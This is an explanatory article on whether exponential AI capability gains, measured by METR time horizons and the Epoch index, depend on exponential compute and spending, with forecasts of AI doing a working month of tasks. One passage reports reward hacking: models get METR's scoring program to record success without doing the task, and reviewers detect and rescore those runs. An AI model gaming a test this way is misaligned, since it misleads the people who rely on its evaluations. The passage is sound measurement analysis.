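# Is exponential AI progress driven by exponential spending? Capability trends, compute growth and forecasts of AI outperforming white-collar workers

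## What is being extrapolated, and what is the objection?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. On several measures, the improvement follows a steep and fairly regular curve. Some researchers and company heads extend that curve a few years ahead and predict that AI will outperform every software engineer and, soon afterwards, every other white-collar worker.

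Over the same years, AI developers' use of computing power, or "compute", grew exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year, and spending on it also rose. If the rising spending produced the rising capability, then a forecast of capability is also a forecast of spending, and anyone who extends the capability curve has to explain who will pay for the compute.

### The extrapolation

The most cited curve comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-4 succeeds half the time at problems that take people about five minutes, according to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, which may be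 a few seconds. METR (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time over the full series at 196 days.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score per model. The ECI places models with different strengths, such as mathematics or coding, on the same scale.

In premise form, the extrapolation runs as follows:

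1. AI capability has grown exponentially for years.
2. The growth will continue at about the same rate for several more years.
3. A system far enough along the curve can do all that a software engineer does and, somewhat further along, all that other white-collar workers do.
4. Therefore AI will outperform all software engineers, and then all white-collar workers, within a few years.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, makes nearly this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that, if the exponential continues, AI will within a few years be "better than humans at essentially everything". He grants that this continuation is not certain, and bases the case for it on a decade-long track record. He extends the argument from coding to other occupations in the same essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes engineers who hand over almost all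 their coding to AI and then claims similar rates of improvement in biology, finance and physics.

A small calculation shows how much the forecasts depend on continued growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 essay by a METR researcher, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of about five hours. Five doublings would bring that to 160 hours, roughly a working month. At seven months per doubling, this would take just under three years. At four months per doubling, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's plot, it would take 20 months.

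The word "exponential" in the opening premise makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, because exponential growth means multiplication. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* illustrates this with temperature: two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one. Time horizon can double because it is measured in minutes, which have a true zero. An index score cannot meaningfully double, and the same progress may appear on an index as a straight line. Neither shape is the correct one. The extrapolation needs a regular trend on some measure that also tracks the ability to do jobs.

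Whether the measures track real capability is a separate dispute, and either answer is compatible with the curve continuing to rise or flattening for lack of money. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. METR has gone some way towards addressing this concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still grow exponentially on these evaluations, but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, for example, the staff found none of them useful.

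### What goes into the curve

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, such as training several small models that differ only in how researchers filtered the text. Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time someone runs it, for example when it reasons for several minutes before returning code. Research compute is training and experimental compute combined.

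The other ingredient is software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the move from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, the design behind today's systems. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods.

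### The objection

The objection takes the same form as the argument it opposes:

1. Over the years in which capability grew exponentially, spending on AI and the compute it bought also grew exponentially.
2. The growth in compute produced most of the growth in capability.
3. Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy for long.
4. Therefore the growth of compute will slow, and the capability curve will bend.

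The causal premise rests on scaling laws, statistical regularities that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it. Under these laws, multiplying compute by a constant factor yields a roughly constant step of improvement. Forethought illustrates this with the early GPT models. Users saw a clear improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each step took about 70 times as much training compute. The returns look even poorer on the technical measure in OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, a model's error in predicting text. Halving that error took a million times as much compute.

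Suppose, as a toy case, that an index of capability stands at 100 and gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute grows tenfold a year for three years. On one path it then continues at that pace, and on the other it slows to tenfold every two years.

| Year | Compute, steady path | Index, steady path | Compute, slowed path | Index, slowed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
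| 3 | 1,000 | 115 | 1,000 | 115 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 125 | 10,000 | 120 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 135 | 100,000 | 125 |

On the steady path, the index rises 5 points a year. On the slowed path, it rises 2.5 points a year from year 3, so a forecaster who expected a score of 125 in year 5 doesn't see it until year 7. Compute on the slowed path still grows exponentially, at a little over threefold a year. Between years 3 and 5, the developer adds 9,000 units of compute, nine times what it added in the first three years combined, but the index rises half as fast as before.

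The same reasoning applies to time horizon, except that a given multiplication of compute is assumed to multiply the horizon by a constant factor. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the doubling time from seven months to fourteen. In either case, the slowdown delays a milestone but does not rule it out.

Software progress complicates the toy case. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, so that effective compute grew twelvefold. If the index follows effective compute, it gains 5.4 points a year. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If software progress continues at threefold, the index still gains 3.9 points a year, little more than a quarter less than before. If software progress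 itself depends on compute, because researchers need experiments to find better methods, it slows in the same proportion and the gain halves to 2.7 points. Much of the disagreement about the objection is over which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

### Three claims that often pass for one

People who raise the objection may mean that compute causes most of the gain, that compute growth cannot last, or that the newest results cost too much per task to be useful. These claims get confused partly because discussions of all three use the word "compute". The first two mainly concern training and experiments, while the third mainly concerns inference.

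Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, formalise the claim that compute has caused most of the gain so far. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the pace of software progress depends on experimental compute, with an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Given steady past growth in both compute and time horizon, the model implies that halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result depends heavily on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware.

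Some recent evidence suggests that AI progress does not depend on compute growth alone. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. After a review inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The conclusion also covers only the acceleration. Compute may well have driven the earlier pace, and may still drive a good part of the present one.

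The claim that compute growth cannot last is a prediction about finance, chips and construction. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, at the current pace, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030. Once funding stops increasing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, the amount of compute that a dollar buys. Yearly compute growth then drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold, and the toy index rises by 0.7 points a year instead of 2.8. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also expects a slowdown because larger projects take longer to build, and investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results from one stage before they pay for the next.

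Such arguments show that the growth must slow at some point, but they are much weaker on when. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in early 2022 that the slowdown might already have begun. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this is no reason to expect it to happen now. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the essay recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. After seven years of rapid scaling, that rule gives the trend only a 22% chance of ending within the next two. However, the objection does propose a mechanism, rising costs, so the rule may not apply. Its proponents should therefore say when they expect the slowdown, and the cost figures at least allow them to attempt an estimate.

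The objection needs both claims to hold, and neither implies the other. Compute could be the main cause of progress and keep growing, if AI products earn enough to pay for it. OpenAI describes such a cycle of stronger models, more revenue and more compute, though Ord, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), doubts that the added compute brings in the revenue. Spending could also level off while software progress keeps capabilities improving at close to the old rate. Ord holds a moderate form of the objection. He expects scaling to matter perhaps half as much as it has since 2020, and he leaves open that new ways of using compute will arrive in time to replace the exhausted ones.

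The claim about cost per task concerns the price of using AI. The relevant measure is hourly cost, which is the cost of running an AI system on a task divided by the hours a human would need. Suppose a system completes a ten-hour task for $500, or $50 an hour, and its successor completes a twenty-hour task for $3,000, or $150 an hour. The time horizon has doubled, but the successor costs more than an engineer paid $100 an hour. Ord suspects that hourly costs have been rising, but he describes his evidence, from limited METR data, as weak and noisy. Anders Cairns Woodruff takes the opposite view in an essay cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

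High prices are possible whether or not either of the other two claims is true. Better software might produce a system with a record time horizon that nobody can afford to run, even while investors are still willing to pay for larger training runs. Or a lack of compute might stop the best systems from improving while the price of what they can already do falls every year, so AI would keep spreading through offices without becoming more capable. An employer choosing between an engineer and an AI system compares prices, so excessive cost could make the prediction about jobs wrong even if the capability trend continues.

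## How fast have AI capabilities grown?

Most of the evidence that AI capabilities have grown quickly and steadily comes from METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon of the best systems rose from tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2023 to tasks that take them roughly 16 hours three years later. The best score on the Epoch index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024.

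### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and precise enough for a program to score the result. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

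METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AI models. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. They adjust this setup on a small group of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main suite six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it processes. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and change the scores where they find it.

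METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, p is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.8.

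The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart, as they are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. Together they imply a b of about 0.58, a curve so shallow that doubling the length of a task from the 50% horizon lowers the predicted success rate only to 40%. A small change in the success rate therefore changes the horizon a lot.

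The two readings are also less independent than they look. METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. Improvement on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths reflect the time needed by a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner.

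### The series since GPT-4

In early 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows below come from that release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
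|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
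| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | at the edge of the suite's range |

The doubling time depends on where one starts counting.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

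Growth is faster when measured from later start dates, which suggests an acceleration around 2024. Some of that acceleration appears only with the new task suite, so its size depends on which set of tasks one trusts. On the revised tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks it probably draws on a slightly different range of difficulty. The growth estimate since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

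Part of the acceleration could also come from measuring difficulty by how many minutes a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets harder for AI in step with the logarithm of human time. In its estimates, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models released in 2024 crossed much of this easier range. GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes, and o1, released that December, reached about 40.

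However, growth stayed fast beyond it. The time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 14 months, which is 4.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Fithian finds the usual assumption roughly correct in this range. The estimate is loose because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which gives doubling times of 4.8 and 2.1 months respectively.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised figures, forecasts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on it can grow much faster than the total compute budget only while it is a small share of that budget. If this explains the fast years, they resulted partly from a one-time shift in how developers used their compute.

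### The November 2026 update

The pace had not yet fallen by 20 November 2026, when METR published results for its harder suite of longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year.

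These figures are well above what the older trend implied. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A 40-hour week is more than twice that. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison spans two task suites, but a slowdown in 2026 would have implied a result below 20 hours.

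The results on judgment were much weaker. Models produced no useful evaluation designs, and they did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the contrast to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move to test models on them.

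A single round of tests cannot show how fast judgment is improving. If no AI-designed evaluation is useful, models could be just short of the standard or nowhere near it, and models from a year earlier would have had the same result. The fast doubling time therefore applies to work that a program can check. Success rates are lower inside companies, where tasks are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

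### How far the figures can be trusted

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the model's 50% point, and few of its tasks are now hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR treats values above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

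With so few hard tasks, the results depend more on details of the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table of horizons predate the correction.

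Cheating raises a similar difficulty. A model sometimes gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, which is called a reward hack. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Their decisions can greatly change the estimated time horizon. For example, a model might appear to succeed in half its attempts at ten-hour tasks but have cheated in a fifth of those successes. If the reviewers count those as failures, its success rate falls from 50% to 40%. If the correction is similar at other task lengths, and the model's success rate declines with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's, its horizon drops from ten hours to five.

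Errors in the human times have been less of a concern for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November, starts from the fact that METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. METR's average leaves out failed attempts, often rests on few people, and gives way to a rough estimate when nobody succeeded. The reanalysis carries this uncertainty through to the final figures:

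- Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The trend holds up better because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If every recorded human time were half the true time, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to harder tasks, a possibility that the reanalysis raises but could not test. Their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. From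 GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times. If the recorded times were right for short tasks but half the true length for long ones, the true number would be 7.5 and the doubling time would be 13% shorter, so METR would have understated the pace.

The reanalysis is a pseudonymous blog post. AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the author has published it for others to check. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* supports the same conclusion, because many curves other than the logistic can fit the relation between task length and success and still produce an exponential trend.

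Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are contrived. The evidence on human times suggests that a biased sample would mainly shift the time horizons without changing their growth rate. The complaint about contrived tasks is harder to dismiss. METR acknowledges that its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalize mistakes. It also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Even if time horizons on these tasks grow steadily, they may be a poor guide to how soon AI can do an engineer's job.

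The past trend is also compatible with different futures. METR tested linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. It rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually flatten, because it has seen no slowing so far. But a logistic curve looks exponential early on, and small differences in the data at that stage lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted the past about equally well but produced very different forecasts. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against a future change in the trend, and predicting such a change requires knowing what drives the growth.

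### A straight line or an exponential?

Progress looks linear rather than exponential on Epoch AI's index, where the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Naam's rule of thumb for comparing the two measures is that, among the models METR tested, about five index points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, a year's gain equals 2.8 to 3 doublings, or one every 4 to 4.3 months. This is close to METR's own doubling time, but the rule comes from METR's results, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

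A third scale is the success rate on a fixed kind of task. The following table starts with a model that has a one-hour horizon and shows the effect of repeatedly doubling that horizon, with the slope of the success curve held at Claude Opus 4.5's value.

| Doublings | 50% time horizon | Index points gained | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 10 | 31% |
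| 4 | 16 hours | 20 | 50% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 30 | 69% |
| 8 | 256 hours | 40 | 84% |

If the doublings come at regular intervals, progress is exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in index points. The success rate speeds up at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%. A straight line on the index is therefore consistent with exponential growth in hours. A real acceleration, such as the one METR reported at Anthropic, would shorten the doubling time in hours and make the index line steeper.

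People who doubt that AI progress is fundamentally exponential prefer the index because it has risen steadily while resources have multiplied. If, for simplicity, we attribute the whole rise to the fourfold yearly growth in training compute, then quadrupling compute raised the index by 14 to 15 points, and another rise of that size would require 16 times the original compute. On this view, capability has risen linearly while compute has grown exponentially.

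The same gains look far more favourable when measured in hours. A gain of 14 to 15 points corresponds to a horizon seven to eight times as long, while compute increased only fourfold, so returns appear to increase. But effective compute grew twelvefold a year, and relative to that growth the return is slightly less than proportional. The claim that AI shows diminishing returns therefore depends on the choice of scale, as does the claim that it grows exponentially.

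Hours are easier to relate to work than index points are. But an employer may gain little from a longer time horizon if its work rarely includes single tasks of that length. If five index points always correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the choice of scale does not affect when a model reaches a given horizon, and slower compute growth would delay it by the same amount on either scale.

### From 16 hours to a working month

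Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. To reach a working month of 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. If we count from May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, the horizon would reach a working month in the spring of 2027 at the faster rate or the spring of 2028 at the slower one.

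The starting point is also uncertain. The table below shows the effect of changing it by the factor of 2.3 from the reanalysis, and of instead using the same model's 80% horizon, which Naam puts at four hours.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 7 hours at 50% (2.3 times lower) | 4.6 | 17 months | 32 months |
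| 37 hours at 50% (2.3 times higher) | 2.2 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 4 hours at 80% success | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |

An error of that size in the horizon shifts the date by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. The choice between the two paces shifts it by a year, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds between seven and 14 months. All these dates assume a constant pace. If the horizon doubled twice at the fast pace and then every seven months, it would reach a working month after about 17 months instead of 12.

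## How fast have money and compute grown?

The main inputs to AI have each grown by a factor of 2.5 to 5 a year, with the training compute of the largest language models growing fastest. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 1,600 times as much. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known.

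OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published the electrical power of its data centres over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converts this power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would supply the same compute. OpenAI's capacity for training, experiments and serving customers grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million.

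Spending has risen almost as steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites both figures and estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

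Anthropic's staff has grown more slowly than its compute spending. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, up from roughly 2,000 a year earlier, according to *Anthropic revised S-1*, a Financial Express article on the company's IPO prospectus.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable AI models | 4.1-fold | 2010 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
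| Training compute, leading language models | about 5-fold | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Research compute, OpenAI | about 3.3-fold | 2018 to 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Total compute, OpenAI | about 4-fold | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3-fold | trend as of November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4-fold | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
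| Staff, Anthropic | 2.7-fold | year to September 2026 | Financial Express |
| World stock of AI chips, by compute | 3-fold | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold per quarter, by compute | 2.5-fold | since 2024 | Epoch AI |

The research compute figure is the roughest. Whitfill and colleagues built their series from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. They found that research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

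How fast training compute has grown depends on which models are counted. For language models as a group, it grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but Epoch AI attributes much of that to language models starting small and catching up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year. For the ten largest AI models of any kind, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers used much less compute than they could have, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips.

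This earlier slowdown is a poor test of whether capability follows compute, because METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019 and falls almost entirely within the slower period. Both trends have been fairly steady since then, so it is hard to tell how a change in one would affect the other.

### Dollars and compute per dollar

A developer's compute grows because it spends more and because each dollar buys more. The two factors multiply:

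growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. If its spending grew threefold a year, compute per dollar grew about 1.37-fold (4.1 / 3). On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, spending accounts for 78% of the growth (ln 3 / ln 4.1) and the increase in compute per dollar accounts for the other 22%.

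Other evidence gives a similar split. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. It also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 while their hardware costs doubled each year, which implies that compute per dollar rose 25% a year. Rounding could explain why these gains are smaller than the factor of 1.37 for OpenAI. If OpenAI's spending grew 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold, the remaining factor would be 1.29.

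Compute per dollar can also fall when demand grows faster than supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026, so a dollar spent renting the same chip bought about 23% less compute. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which protects it from such increases, but in the third quarter it needed more than it had booked. It bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

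Anthropic's spending therefore overstates how much its compute grew that quarter. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the quarter's bill at $9.86 billion, 4.8 times the roughly $2.05 billion spent in the same quarter of 2025. The 2025 figure is Sacra's nine-month total minus the first half's $2.33 billion. The price premium on short-term compute is not public, but if it was 50% over booked compute, the $5 billion bought what would normally cost $3.3 billion, and the bill at normal prices would have grown fourfold.

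Growth in raw compute can also understate growth in the work chips can do for customers. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew only 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculations per second, because running a model often depends more on how fast chips can move data than on how fast they can calculate. By this comparison, each unit of raw compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The comparison covers only one year and is a poor guide to training, where raw calculation matters more.

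The leading developers' compute has grown partly because they use a larger share of the world's AI chips than before. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI's share of the total grew by about a third. The five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's central estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million it estimates were in operation. Their compute can grow faster than the world's supply only until they use most of that supply.

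### If spending stopped growing

The table below shows how fast a developer's compute would grow at different rates of spending growth if price-performance continued to improve by 30% a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of compute | Compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 6 months | 59 times the start |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 18 times |
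| 1.5-fold | 1.95-fold | 12 months | 7 times |
| none | 1.3-fold | 32 months | 2.2 times |

If a developer's budget stayed flat, its compute would grow at about a fifth of the previous rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if the budget still doubled every year, which would be extraordinary in most industries, after three years the developer would have less than a third of the compute it would have had at the previous rate.

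These figures apply to developers that rent compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, because they pay again each year for everything they use. A developer that buys chips can expand its compute faster on a flat budget at first, because last year's chips still work. Epoch AI notes that the world's stock of AI compute could therefore keep growing for years after investment levelled off.

By its estimates, the stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which means buyers added about 13.3 million that year. Suppose they then spent the same amount each year, bought 30% more compute each year and retired nothing. The stock would reach roughly 37 million by the end of 2026, 60 million by the end of 2027 and 89 million by the end of 2028. Annual growth would fall from threefold in 2025 to 1.9-fold in 2026, 1.6-fold in 2027 and 1.5-fold in 2028, approaching 1.3-fold in the long run.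 Holding spending flat would therefore slow the growth of the world's compute sharply in the first year, but the full effect would take several years.

### Training runs, experiments and customers

Only part of a developer's compute goes into new models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released.

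Because of this shift towards customers, OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than its total compute. If research's share fell from two-thirds at the end of 2024 to half at the end of 2025, research compute grew 3.4-fold, while total compute grew 4.5-fold.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's compute bill as follows, with the outlet's estimates in the last two rows.

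| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, while its cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled. The first figure includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, so if employees now use Claude much more than they did a year ago, research compute grew less than fivefold. A compute shortage held down the cost of serving customers because Anthropic could not meet all the demand.

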